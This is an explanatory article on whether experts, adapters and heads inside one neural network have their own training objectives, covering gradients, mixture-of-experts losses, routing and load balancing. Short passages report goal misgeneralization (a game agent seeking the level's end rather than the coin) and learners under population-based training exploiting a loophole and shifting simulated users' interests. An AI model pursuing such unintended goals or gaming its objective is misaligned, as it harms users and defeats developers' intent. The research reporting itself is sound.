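# Separate objectives for experts, adapters and heads inside one neural network

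## What it means for part of a network to have its own objective

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose a measure of error, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Many large networks today contain components that engineers call experts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card of an open-weight language model that the Chinese company released in July 2026, lists 896 experts, of which 16 process any given piece of text. The word "expert" suggests that each component is a specialist, which raises the question of whether developers train each one for its own purpose.

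Parts of a network usually do not have their own objectives. In the standard recipe, as *EMO* (2026) describes it, developers train the whole model, including its experts, to predict the next piece of text, and add some auxiliary terms to keep training stable. Other arrangements come closer to giving a part its own objective. When a part has one, developers can specify, test and replace it separately, much as they could one of the AI services from which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building advanced AI. Otherwise, they can only judge it, and safely change it, together with the rest of the network.

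### Loss, gradient and shared layers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss is the number that training reduces, and *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) gives its usual form for one token as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and zero for a probability of 1. The average loss over a dataset is the training objective, or simply the objective. The objective depends on the data, so the same formula averaged over legal contracts and over Python code gives two different objectives.

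The gradient has one entry for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one pass, working backwards from the loss and multiplying derivatives along the way, so the entry for an early parameter depends on the later parameters between it and the output.

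A network with two parameters illustrates this. It multiplies its input by *u*, then multiplies the result by *a*. With input 1, *u* = 2 and *a* = 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 5, the squared-error loss is 1. The gradient is 4 for *a* and 6 for *u*, where the 6 is twice the error times the current value of *a*. If training subtracts one hundredth of each gradient from its parameter, *a* becomes 2.96, *u* becomes 1.94, and the loss drops to about 0.55.

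A second output, added to the same network, multiplies the same intermediate result by *b* = 2 and gives 4, where the right answer is 6. Both outputs depend on *u*, so *u* is a shared layer, meaning parameters that every input passes through whichever output is in use. The second loss has a gradient of −8 for *u*, so training on it raises *u*, while training on the first loss lowers it. Researchers call this a gradient conflict. If developers train on the second loss alone, *u* rises to 2.08 and the first output goes from 6 to 6.24, further from its target of 5, although *a* has not changed. This change to an output that nobody was training is called spillover.

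### Where experts, adapters and heads sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers (7,168 in Kimi K3) and passes the lists through a stack of layers (93 in Kimi K3). In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately.

Experts take the place of the feed-forward network. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), every token passes through the same attention stage, a router activates the experts with the highest scores for that token, and the layer combines their outputs in a weighted sum. The experts run side by side, and the sum goes on to the next layer's attention. The router is small. In the standard design that *RouterInterp* (2026) describes, it is one learned matrix that turns the token's list of numbers into a score for each expert,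 followed by a function that converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one.

Other models also have many experts. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 256 experts in a layer, of which the router picks 8, plus a shared expert that runs for every token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer, according to the analysis in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), and its model card lists 92 such layers, for a total of more than 82,000 experts. Based on the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3*, each expert has about 33 million parameters, and together they hold roughly 2.7 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion. Before the experts process a token, a projection shared by all the routed experts in a layer halves the token's list of 7,168 numbers. A second shared projection then expands their combined output again.

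Without correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others undertrained. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use. This adds a term to the objective, but the term concerns how many tokens each expert gets, not what kind of work it should do.

An adapter is a small set of new parameters that developers add to a model they have already trained. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a form that is now very common. Much of a transformer consists of matrices that multiply a list of numbers *x*. Where the original model computes *Wx*, the adapted one computes *Wx* + *BAx*, in which *A* and *B* are two thin matrices. The adapter receives the same input as *W* and adds its result to *W*'s. Hu and colleagues placed their adapters only in the attention stage. During training, they freeze *W* and update only *A* and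 *B*. *B* starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original.

A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while *A* and *B* at rank 4 have about 98,000 in total. Developers switch tasks by subtracting one task's product *BA* from the weights and adding another's.

A head is the block above the top layer that turns the shared layers' output into the answer for one task. The next-token head of Kimi K3 turns 7,168 numbers into about 160,000 scores, one for each entry in the vocabulary. Developers can put a second head next to it, for example one that outputs a single number estimating whether the model's answer is correct. (An attention head is something else, one of many parallel units inside the attention stage.)

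A stop-gradient is an operation that passes a value forward unchanged and lets no gradient back through it. Developers might place one between the top shared layer and a second head, so that the head can use what the shared layers compute without its loss changing them. Freezing a parameter fixes its value but does not block the gradient. In the two-output network above, freezing *a* keeps it at 3, but the first loss still changes *u*. A stop-gradient below *a* would prevent the first loss from changing *u* at all.

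### Separate objectives, divisions of labour and learned goals

In the strict sense, a part has a separate objective when only its own loss changes its parameters. You can check this by tracing each loss backwards and listing the parameters it reaches. In the small network, only the first loss reaches *a* and only the second reaches *b*, so each has a separate objective. Both losses reach *u*, so it has none. A LoRA adapter trained alone on one task also has a separate objective. Hu and colleagues represent each task by its own dataset, and only the loss on that dataset changes that task's *A* and *B*. The experts in a standard language model don't have separate objectives, because one prediction loss reaches all of them and it scores the model's final output, not any expert's contribution.

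Dividing labour is a much weaker condition than having separate objectives. A goalkeeper and a striker do different work to win the same match, and parts of a network can likewise do different work under one loss. Geoffrey Hinton explains how this happens in a small system of experts in *Mixtures of Experts*, a lecture for an introductory course. The gating network (his term for the router) picks experts case by case, and an expert does not learn from cases for which it is not picked. An expert that is slightly better early on at some type of input therefore comes to specialise in it. A single error function trains all the experts and the gating network.

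*Giving Up Control* (2020) extends shared reward to single neurons, treating each as a learning agent. In a pole-balancing simulation, every neuron receives the same reward at each step, based on the whole network's performance. The paper points out that this reward alone induces no competition between the neurons. So parts of a network can specialise under a common objective but need not, and their specialisation is not evidence of separate objectives. For example, an expert that processes mostly French text may have come to do so entirely through the common loss.

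In a third sense, an "objective" is a learned goal, meaning one that a trained system behaves as if it were pursuing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the training algorithm from the network it produces, and observes that the network might itself search for ways to reach some objective. That objective is not guaranteed to be the one the developers used. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells a standard example, in which developers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin. During training, the coin was at the end of the level. The agent learned to go to the end of the level instead, which became visible when the coin was somewhere else. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the developers specified the objective correctly.

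Learned goals are defined by behaviour, which makes them hard to ascribe to parts of a network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, defines a motivation by the actions it favours. It presents this as a way to predict a system's outputs and doesn't claim that anything resembling a motivation exists inside the system. A whole model acts, so one can observe what it seems to pursue. An expert in Kimi K3 takes in 3,584 numbers for one token and outputs another 3,584, so it is hard to say what it would look like for that expert to pursue the coin or the end of the level in a game.

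Even for whole models, behaviour in training may not show what motivates them. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that identical behaviour in training can lead to very different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it. A separate objective is easier to establish, because one only has to trace gradients, but it reveals less about how the trained part will behave on unfamiliar inputs. For example, an adapter that a developer trained alone on customer-service letters certainly has its own objective, but that doesn't show whether the adapted model has learned to solve customers' problems or just to sound apologetic.

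### How parts influence each other

The strict definition covers only gradients, but parts of a network can also affect one another through activations and selection. To know how separate the parts are, one has to check all three.

In terms of gradients, whether a part has its own objective depends on which loss changes its parameters. Under end-to-end training, developers train all parts together on one loss at the final output, so the same loss changes every part, though not every example does. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* notes that experts the router does not select for a token contribute nothing to the output there, so the prediction loss on that token gives them no gradient through that layer's output. They still train on the common loss, but only on other tokens.

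Activations, the numbers that flow forward through the network, connect each part to the parts that supply its input and the parts that use its output. Blocking gradients leaves these connections in place. Suppose a stop-gradient between *u* and *b* in the small network prevents the second loss from changing *u*. The first loss can still change *u*, and its first step takes *u* from 2 to 1.94. The second output then falls from 4 to 3.88, further from its target of 6. Training on the first loss has made *b* do worse, even though only the second loss ever changes *b*. LoRA avoids this problem as long as the original model stays frozen. If the developers later update that model, the adapter receives inputs that differ from the ones it was trained on, and its output feeds into layers that have also changed.

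Selection concerns who decides which version of a system to keep, and on what grounds. Developers usually train several versions, or one at several settings, compare them, and discard most. This shapes the result without any gradient. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how strongly it can do so when the loss stays the same.

In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test, a learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. They added a loophole in which predicting more than 0.5 for one quantity makes the other less variable at the next step, which lowers future losses. Ordinary gradient training almost never found the loophole, because each step responds only to the present loss and the loophole makes the present loss worse. They then added population-based training, which trains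 many learners in parallel and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations now often exploited the loophole, because learners that happened to use it scored better when compared, so their parameters were copied.

These problems are deliberately tiny and designed to make a learner's failure easy to see. A larger simulation of news recommendation gave a similar result. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and it also shifted its simulated users' interests faster and further. This held only for learners with more than 60 percent accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

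Whether a part of a network has its own objective depends heavily on whether developers select whole models or individual parts. If they compare whole models, a weak expert can remain in a strong model because it is never tested by itself. If they compare adapters one at a time, each on its own task, selection reinforces the separation that the gradients established. But selection can also undo that separation if a developer trains ten versions of each of two adapters and keeps the pair that scores best together, because the two can end up fitted to each other even though they never shared a gradient.

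## One loss over a blend of experts, or one that makes them compete

The experts in a standard language model train on a loss that scores their combined output. Decades earlier, designers of much smaller systems of experts also considered scoring each expert's output separately. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues showed that this choice largely determines how much one expert's training depends on the other experts' outputs.

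Their system combined several small expert networks with a gating network, or router. They wanted to avoid interference, the slow learning and poor generalisation that result when one network trains on different subtasks at different times. Separate experts should help, provided each training case changes only the experts that handle it. But the earlier systems they looked at, including one that Jacobs had worked on, used a loss that did not encourage the experts to learn separately in this way.

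### Three error functions

The target is *d*, the output of expert *i* is *oᵢ*, and the gate's weight for that expert is *pᵢ*. For simplicity, each output is a single number. Jacobs and colleagues wrote the first two functions without the factor ½, which only rescales them.

The blended loss is the squared error of the weighted average *m* of all the outputs:

E = ½(d − m)², where m = Σ pⱼoⱼ

If *oᵢ* rises slightly, *m* rises by *pᵢ* times as much, and the error changes with *m* at the rate −(*d* − *m*). The gradient for expert *i*'s output is the product, −*pᵢ*(*d* − *m*). Training therefore adjusts each expert to cancel the whole group's remaining error, so a change in one expert changes the error that all the others are trained to cancel. According to Jacobs and colleagues, experts trained this way cooperate well, but the solutions tend to use many experts for each case. One could add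 penalties that favour a single active expert, but Jacobs and colleagues considered it simpler to change the error function.

For their replacement, which one might call the random-pick loss, they imagined that the gate picks one expert at random, with probability *pᵢ*, and that this expert alone gives the answer. The loss is the average error over the possible picks:

E = Σ pⱼ · ½(d − oⱼ)²

Only one term of this sum contains *oᵢ*, so the gradient is −*pᵢ*(*d* − *oᵢ*). No other expert's output appears in it.

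In their experiments, they used a third function because it performed better. This mixture loss places a Gaussian (a bell-shaped probability curve) around each expert's output, adds the curves up using the gate's weights, and takes minus the logarithm of the total at the target:

E = −log Σ pⱼ exp(−½(d − oⱼ)²)

Differentiating the logarithm gives one over the sum, and differentiating the only term that contains *oᵢ* gives that term times (*d* − *oᵢ*). The gradient is therefore −*hᵢ*(*d* − *oᵢ*), where *hᵢ* is expert *i*'s term divided by the sum. Hinton calls *hᵢ* the posterior probability of the expert, meaning the probability that expert *i*'s curve produced the target. It depends on the gate's weight and on how close the expert came to the target compared with the others.

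### The same expert under each loss

Suppose the target is 3, the gate gives two experts a weight of 0.5 each, and expert 1 outputs 2. The table shows the gradient for expert 1's output. A negative number means training raises the output towards 3.

| Loss | Expert 2 outputs 0 | Expert 2 outputs 6 | Expert 2 outputs 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blended | −1 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Random-pick | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
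| Mixture | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.38 |

Expert 1 outputs 2, which is too low. When expert 2 outputs 0, the blend is 1, which is also too low, so the blended loss raises expert 1's output. When expert 2 outputs 6, the blend is 4, which is too high, so the loss lowers expert 1's output and moves it further from the right answer, even though expert 1 outputs 2 in both cases.

The random-pick gradient is the same in every column. The mixture gradient is the same when expert 2 outputs 0 or 6 only because both are 3 away from the target. In both cases, expert 1's term in the sum is about 54 times expert 2's, so expert 1's share is 0.98. That share falls to 0.38 if expert 2 outputs exactly 3. Under the mixture loss, expert 2 can therefore change the size of expert 1's gradient, but the sign depends only on expert 1's own error.

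The example also shows why the mixture loss might work better early in training. When expert 2 outputs 0, its random-pick gradient is −1.5, three times that of expert 1, so the worse expert changes faster. Under the mixture loss, expert 2's gradient is only about −0.05, against −0.98 for expert 1, so training mostly improves the expert that already fits the case best.

### The coupling that remains through the gate

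Under the random-pick loss, each expert has a nearly separate objective. Only its own error changes its parameters, but the gate's weight for that expert multiplies the error, and the gate trains on how the experts compare with one another.

The gate computes expert *i*'s weight *pᵢ* from a score, and the gradient for that score is *pᵢ* times the difference between the expert's error and the weighted average error. When expert 2 outputs 0, the errors are 0.5 and 4.5 and the average is 2.5, so the gradient for expert 1's score is −1 and its weight grows. If training subtracts a tenth of the gradient from each score, expert 1's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.55, and the gradient for its output goes from −0.5 to −0.55. When expert 2 outputs 3, expert 1 has an above-average error, so its weight shrinks.

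For the mixture loss, Jacobs and Jordan derive an even simpler rule in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, in which training moves each weight *pᵢ* towards the share *hᵢ*. In both cases, other experts affect how much an expert learns from a case but cannot reverse the direction. The experts compete only in that the weights add up to one, so a better expert takes weight from the rest. Each expert has its own error formula, but the whole system selects the data over which that error is averaged, and an objective depends on both.

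Jacobs and Jordan also tested whether competition matches tasks to suitable experts. In their simulation, a system had to identify an object on an artificial retina in some cases and locate it in others. One of its three experts was a single-layer network, which was enough to locate objects but too simple to identify them. In every run, the single-layer expert learned to locate objects and one of the larger experts learned to identify them. However, the gate received a label for the current task, so it did not have to discover that there were two tasks.

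### Vowels

Jacobs and colleagues tested the mixture loss on recordings of 75 speakers pronouncing four vowels. Two frequencies described each recording, and each expert could draw only one straight line between classes. They trained each system on 50 speakers and tested it on the other 25, running 25 simulations per system.

Mixtures of four and eight experts took on average 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the training data to reach a fixed error. Ordinary networks with similar numbers of parameters took 2,209 and 2,435. All of them classified 90 percent of the test cases correctly, so the mixtures' only advantage was training speed. At the start, the gate weighted all experts equally, and their decision lines all moved towards the same compromise. Once an expert happened to get more of its error from one pair of vowels, its line moved towards that pair and the experts separated. In the end,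 the gate gave only two or three experts weights noticeably above zero, even when eight were available.

This experiment compares experts with undivided networks. It doesn't show how the same experts would have done under the blended loss.

*Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991), a follow-up with ten vowels, did find better accuracy. When both received only the two frequencies, mixtures misclassified 15.1 percent of recordings from new speakers, compared with 23.3 percent for single networks. By the end of training, the gate nearly always gave one expert a weight close to 1, so the coupling between experts had mostly disappeared. The gate's input strongly influenced how it divided the cases. With frequencies alone, the experts split the vowels roughly by tongue position. When the gate also received the speaker's identity, they split the speakers roughly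 into men, women and children.

### Assigning the subtasks in advance

Developers can remove the coupling between experts by choosing each expert's subtask themselves. Hampshire and Waibel (1989), in *Connectionist Architectures for Multi-Speaker Phoneme Recognition*, built a system to distinguish the consonants b, d and g in the speech of six Japanese announcers. They first trained a separate module on each speaker's recordings, then combined the modules. Jacobs and colleagues note that these modules avoided the problem with the blended loss because each one trained on a preassigned subtask.

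In one version, they also trained the gate independently, to recognise who was speaking. Every part then had a separate objective in the strict sense, and the system recognised 98.3 percent of the consonants. A second version, called Meta-Pi, trained the gate on the error of the combined output and reached 98.4 percent. A single network trained on all six speakers got 95.9 percent. Both modular systems had about 144,000 connections and the single network had 6,233, so size may explain part of the difference. Adding up the outputs of three ordinary networks, each trained on all the speakers with a different loss, gave 97.1 percent.

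Hampshire and Waibel report in *The Meta-Pi Network* that the trained gate never used the module for one of the male speakers. The gate combined other men's modules instead, and the system still recognised 99.8 percent of his speech. The unused module was accurate on its own speaker but poor on the other five, so it added nothing to the gate's objective. A part trained on a fully separate objective can therefore have no effect on the finished system.

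Preassigned subtasks can also work better than the ones that joint training finds. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, trained five experts and a gate together on handwritten digits, using the blended loss. The gate used only three of the experts. They then trained five experts on two digits each, froze them, and trained a gate to choose among them. To compare the two divisions, they froze each gate and trained new experts under it. The test error was 0.12 with the gate from joint training and 0.08 with the gate that had learned the assigned pairs. On a mixture of digits and pictures of clothing, the errors were 0.15 and 0.10. The gate could therefore represent a better division than the one joint training found.

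### Joint and individual performance

Hinton warns that training on the average of several predictors can overfit badly, because it makes the model much more powerful than training each predictor separately. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, using ensembles, which are groups of networks whose predictions are averaged with fixed weights and no gate. They trained eight kinds of ensemble to classify photographs, either on the loss of the averaged prediction (joint training) or on each member's own loss (individual training), and measured the accuracy of the averaged prediction in both cases. Individual training was more accurate every time, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. Five copies of the network ResNet-18, for example, reached 68.1 percent accuracy with individual training and 62.7 percent with joint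 training.

Their explanation starts from an identity that, for squared error, dates back to the 1990s. The joint loss equals the average individual loss minus the diversity, which measures how far the members' outputs lie from their average. In the earlier example with outputs 2 and 6 and a target of 3, the individual losses average 2.5 and the diversity is 2, so the joint loss is 0.5. The individual part contributes −0.5 to expert 1's gradient and the diversity part contributes +1. The push away from the target therefore comes entirely from the diversity part, which rewards disagreement.

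Members can increase diversity without learning anything useful. If one adds 10 to its output and another subtracts 10, the average stays the same but the measured diversity becomes much larger. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion, and found that it can lower the training loss without a matching improvement on new data.

Two papers on systems with a gate report drawbacks to training the experts on a blended loss. *Mixture of experts surrogate model for the homogenization of open-porous materials* (2026) compares two ways of training a ten-expert model of porous materials. Training all the weights on the blended squared error gave a slightly lower training loss than training only the gate, but more overfitting and a higher final error on one of the validation sets. Kossmann, Jia and Aiken (2022), in *Optimizing Mixture of Experts using Dynamic Recompilations*, describe software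 that supports both the blended loss ("cooperation loss") and the random-pick loss ("specification loss"). They report that the random-pick loss gives better results, although the blended loss is more common and easier to add to existing software.

The router and the experts can train on different signals. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, split the joint loss into its individual and diversity terms and used a stop-gradient to keep the diversity term from changing the experts. Each expert trained only on its own error, weighted by the router. They kept the experts' training fixed and varied what the routers learned from, so their experiment does not test whether experts do better with individual training.

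The diversity term contains useful information for a router. Suppose two experts output 2 and 4 and the target is 3. The average individual loss is 0.5 however the router weights them, but the blended loss is zero if the weights are equal, because the errors cancel. Training a router only on individual losses does not push it toward equal weights. In Veselý and Jitaru's experiments, letting the routers learn from the diversity term improved performance by about 5 percent on average on three of four tasks, but not on the fourth, recognising house numbers in photographs. The experts also became more accurate individually, even though their own training signal had the same form in both conditions. Adding more routers and averaging their weights also improved performance by up to about 10 percent on three tasks, with little gain beyond 16 routers. The networks were small, with 2 to 32 experts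 that each predicted the final answer.

### Why hidden layers are different

All the separate losses above compare an expert's output with a known answer. In a language model, the experts sit in hidden layers. The training data contain the next token but not the right values for those layers, and many different values there could lead to the same prediction, so there is no *d* for either the random-pick loss or the mixture loss.

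Experts in a hidden layer instead receive a gradient *g* for the layer's combined output, which backpropagation computes from the prediction loss. The output of expert *i* enters the combination with weight *pᵢ*, so its gradient is *pᵢg*. This has the same form as the gradient of the blended loss, where *g* is −(*d* − *m*). *g* is the same for every expert that processes the token, and it depends on their combined output. It gives a direction in which the combined output should move, but no target to compare each expert's output with. By default, then, experts in hidden layers train in the cooperative way that Jacobs and colleagues wanted to avoid.

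One solution is to measure each part's effect at the final output. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, freeze a language model, place several small adapters at one point in one layer, and compute the model's final loss with each adapter in turn. For each training example, only the adapter with the lowest loss gets a gradient. This is an extreme version of the mixture loss, with the best expert's share always set to 1. A balancing term prevents one adapter from being selected for every example.

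These losses can't be computed when the model is in use, because the right answer is unknown. Yu and colleagues then choose the adapter with the most confident prediction, which may not be the best one. They prove that the expected loss exceeds that of a perfect choice by at most the largest possible loss times the rate of wrong choices. Competition therefore helps only if the adapters gain more from specialising than the system loses by picking the wrong one.

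This would take a lot of computation for experts throughout a large model. In Kimi K3, scoring the 16 experts that process one token in a layer would take 16 runs through all the layers above it, and this would be repeated for each of the 92 layers that have experts. Those layers would also be changing during training, whereas Yu and colleagues compare their adapters inside a fixed model.

An approach that takes less compute keeps the shared gradient but concentrates most of each token's weight on a few experts. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) adds a penalty that favours this, and measures coupling by how strongly the weighted gradients of different experts align. If no expert's gradient is longer than *G*, the total coupling on a token is at most *G*² times one minus the sum of the squared weights. For two experts, that limit is 0.5*G*² with equal weights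 and 0.18*G*² with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A lower limit doesn't guarantee less coupling, because the actual coupling may be well below the limit in either case.

Even experts that have a target need their own parameters. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives each expert its own objective for choosing actions, calculated on the observations that suit that expert. The experts could in principle be updated independently, but updating them one after another made training severely unstable, which the paper links to network size and the parameters the experts share. The developers switched to summing the experts' losses and updating everything together, so each expert's loss also changes parameters that the other experts use.

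## How a single loss trains the router, the chosen experts and the shared layers

The experts inside a language model have no targets of their own, so the prediction loss at the end of the network trains them. One can find which parameters that loss changes by following a token forward through a layer and then following the gradient back.

### One token forward

A token reaches the experts as a list of numbers *x*. The router's matrix has one row *wᵢ* for each expert, and multiplying that row by *x* gives the expert's score *zᵢ*. The layer keeps the *k* highest scores and drops the rest, which engineers call top-k selection. In the version that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, analyse, the scores of the chosen experts then become weights:

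pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The weights *pᵢ* are normalized over the chosen experts only, so they add up to one. Each chosen expert turns *x* into an output *oᵢ*, and their combined output is *y* = Σ *pᵢoᵢ*. The layer adds *y* to *x* and passes the total to the later layers and the head, which turn it into a prediction. The loss measures the error in that prediction.

Top-k selection makes the output jump at boundaries where a chosen and an unchosen expert have equal scores, because a tiny change in *x* can swap one expert for the other. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study these boundaries in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. Backpropagation does not account for the jumps, because it treats the set of chosen experts as fixed.

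### The gradient back

Backpropagation works down through the later layers and arrives with *g*, the gradient for the combined output *y*. As before, a chosen expert's output receives the gradient *pᵢg*. For its score, Jin and colleagues derive:

gradient for zᵢ = pᵢ(aᵢ − Σ pⱼaⱼ), where aᵢ = g · oᵢ

The gradient for the expert's parameters is *pᵢg* multiplied by the derivatives of the expert's output. *aᵢ* estimates how the loss would change if the layer added more of that expert's output, so lower is better. Training raises a chosen expert's score if its *aᵢ* is below the weighted average and lowers the score if it is above. An unchosen expert gets zero gradient for both its score and its parameters.

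In the earlier example, the target is 3 and two experts with equal weights output 2 and 0, so the blend is 1 and *g* is −2. Suppose a third expert has a slightly lower score and would output 4, but doesn't run because *k* is 2.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Output | 2 | 0 | (4, not computed) |
| Gradient for output | −1 | −1 | 0 |
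| Gradient for score | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The blend is too low, so training raises both outputs. It also moves weight from expert 2 to expert 1, whose output is closer to the target. The score gradients of −1 and +1 match those of the random-pick loss here only because the two weights are equal.

Expert 3 would have been the best expert to combine with expert 1, because their outputs, 2 and 4, average to the target of 3. The gradient doesn't reflect this, because the layer never computed expert 3's output. Expert 3 can still be selected if the other experts' scores change. If training subtracts a tenth of the gradient from each score, the scores become 1.10, 0.90 and 0.95. Expert 3 now replaces expert 2, although its own score has not moved, and the blend rises to about 2.93. The same swap would have happened if expert 3's output had been −10, and the blend would then have fallen to about −3.6.

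With *k* = 1, the single chosen expert has weight 1 and the average equals its own *aᵢ*, so the prediction loss gives the router no gradient. Some layers skip the normalisation. In *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) train a layer in which a sigmoid function turns each score separately into a weight between 0 and 1. The score gradient is then *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)*aᵢ*, which doesn't compare the expert with the others, although *g* still depends on the combined output.

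The router and the experts also train in closely related ways. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that the gradients for the row *wᵢ* and for each row of the matrices with which expert *i* reads *x* are all multiples of *x*, so both build up from the same tokens. In the open model OLMoE, they removed the part of the experts' input along the router's row, one layer at a time, while keeping the choice of experts and their weights unchanged. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical one of 32 other directions. A router row therefore seems to capture something that its expert uses, and replacing either one alone would probably reduce accuracy.

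### What the shared layers receive

The signal *g* that a token's experts share comes entirely from the prediction loss and reaches them through the same later layers, including the experts in those layers. An expert in layer 10 therefore learns to be useful to layers 11 and above as they currently are, and its training signal changes when those layers change.

Attention in the later layers also connects positions in the text, so the *g* for one token includes the losses on later predictions that used it. An expert that was not chosen for the current token can still get a gradient from the prediction made there if it processed an earlier token in the same text.

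The attention parameters train on every token, because every token passes through them. In Kimi K3, a routed expert with an average load processes only 16 of every 896 tokens, so the attention stage of the same layer trains on 56 times as many. Gradients reach the layers below both directly from the sum of *x* and *y* and through the router and the chosen experts, so the shared layers adapt to the experts above them.

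Experts process different tokens, but they all train on the same objective, the common loss. Tokens that skip an expert add exactly zero to its gradient, so its gradient is that of the common loss. One could argue that the average loss on an expert's own tokens is a separate objective, since the same formula averaged over different data gives a different objective. But the loss on each token depends on the combined output of all the chosen experts, and it trains the shared layers along with them. The common loss also trains the router, so the division of tokens among experts changes throughout training.

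Experts can still learn from a shared final loss when the data are permanently divided among them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using a predefined hash function instead of a learned router in the first few blocks. The function picks experts from the token's identity alone, so the same token always goes to the same experts. Those experts still receive *pᵢg* from the final loss, whereas Hampshire and Waibel's speech modules each trained alone on one speaker.

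### The load-balancing loss

Uneven routing reinforces itself. As Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, explain, an expert that gets slightly more tokens early on also gets more training, which makes it better and attracts still more tokens. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, write the load-balancing loss that counters this as:

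L = α Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here *fᵢ* is the expert's load relative to an equal share, so a fair load is 1. *Pᵢ* is the expert's average weight over all tokens. In the common version, the weights *sᵢ* come from converting the scores of all experts, chosen or not, into values that add up to one. The constant α sets the penalty's strength. Because *fᵢ* is based on a count, it has no gradient, so training can lower this loss only by reducing *Pᵢ* for the busy experts.

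Hou and Yurtsever work out the gradient for one expert's score on one token in a batch of *T* tokens:

(α/T) · sᵢ(fᵢ − Σ sⱼfⱼ)

Suppose expert 1 processes every token in the batch, expert 2 processes 80 percent and expert 3 processes 20 percent. Their relative loads are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3. For the token in the table, the gradients are about 0.17, 0.06 and −0.23, each times α/*T*. Expert 3's score now rises, although the router did not send the token to it. Expert 1's score falls, whereas the prediction loss raises it, so the two losses conflict over the same parameters.

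The balancing loss changes every row of the router on every token. It does not reach the experts in the same layer, because their outputs do not appear in the formula, and it does not reach anything above. But the scores depend on *x*, so the loss's gradient continues down into the attention stage and all the layers below, including their experts. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) questions whether the feed-forward network in layer 1 should be responsible for load balancing in layer 10. In early experiments by Neitemeier and colleagues, balancing gradients without an upper limit made the attention stage numerically unstable.

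The load-balancing term is a second loss on the router and the shared layers. Wang and colleagues call the gradients it adds interference gradients. If its weight α is small, tokens concentrate on a few experts, and if α is large, the predictions get noticeably worse.

Ahrac and colleagues measured how the interference affects the router. They trained two models with a billion parameters from the same starting point, one with a balancing loss and one without. In the three layers they compared, the average cosine similarity between router rows (1 means they point the same way) was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. The more similar the rows are, the less well the router can distinguish between experts. The model with the balancing loss also had a penalty on very large scores, so the balancing loss may not account for the whole difference.

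### Balancing without a gradient

Wang and colleagues replaced the balancing loss with a bias *bᵢ* that the layer adds to each expert's score before top-k selection. After every training step, the bias of each underloaded expert rises by a fixed amount, such as 0.001, and the bias of each overloaded expert falls by the same amount. The bias affects which experts the layer chooses but not their weights in the output, and it receives no gradient.

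In the three-expert example, expert 3 is underloaded and the other two are overloaded, so the 0.05 gap between their scores shrinks by 0.002 per step. If nothing else changed, expert 3 would catch up after 25 steps and then start to process this token, and the prediction loss would train it on the token. The rule therefore changes the experts' training data without adding a term to the objective. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) notes that, in a mixture-of-experts layer without a balancing loss, the router gets gradient only through the weights of the chosen experts.

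Wang and colleagues compared the two methods in models with one billion and three billion parameters. With the balancing loss, the busiest expert's load was 72 and 52 percent above an equal share, respectively. With the bias, it was 4 percent above in both models. Perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, fell by less than 1 percent with the bias, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one.

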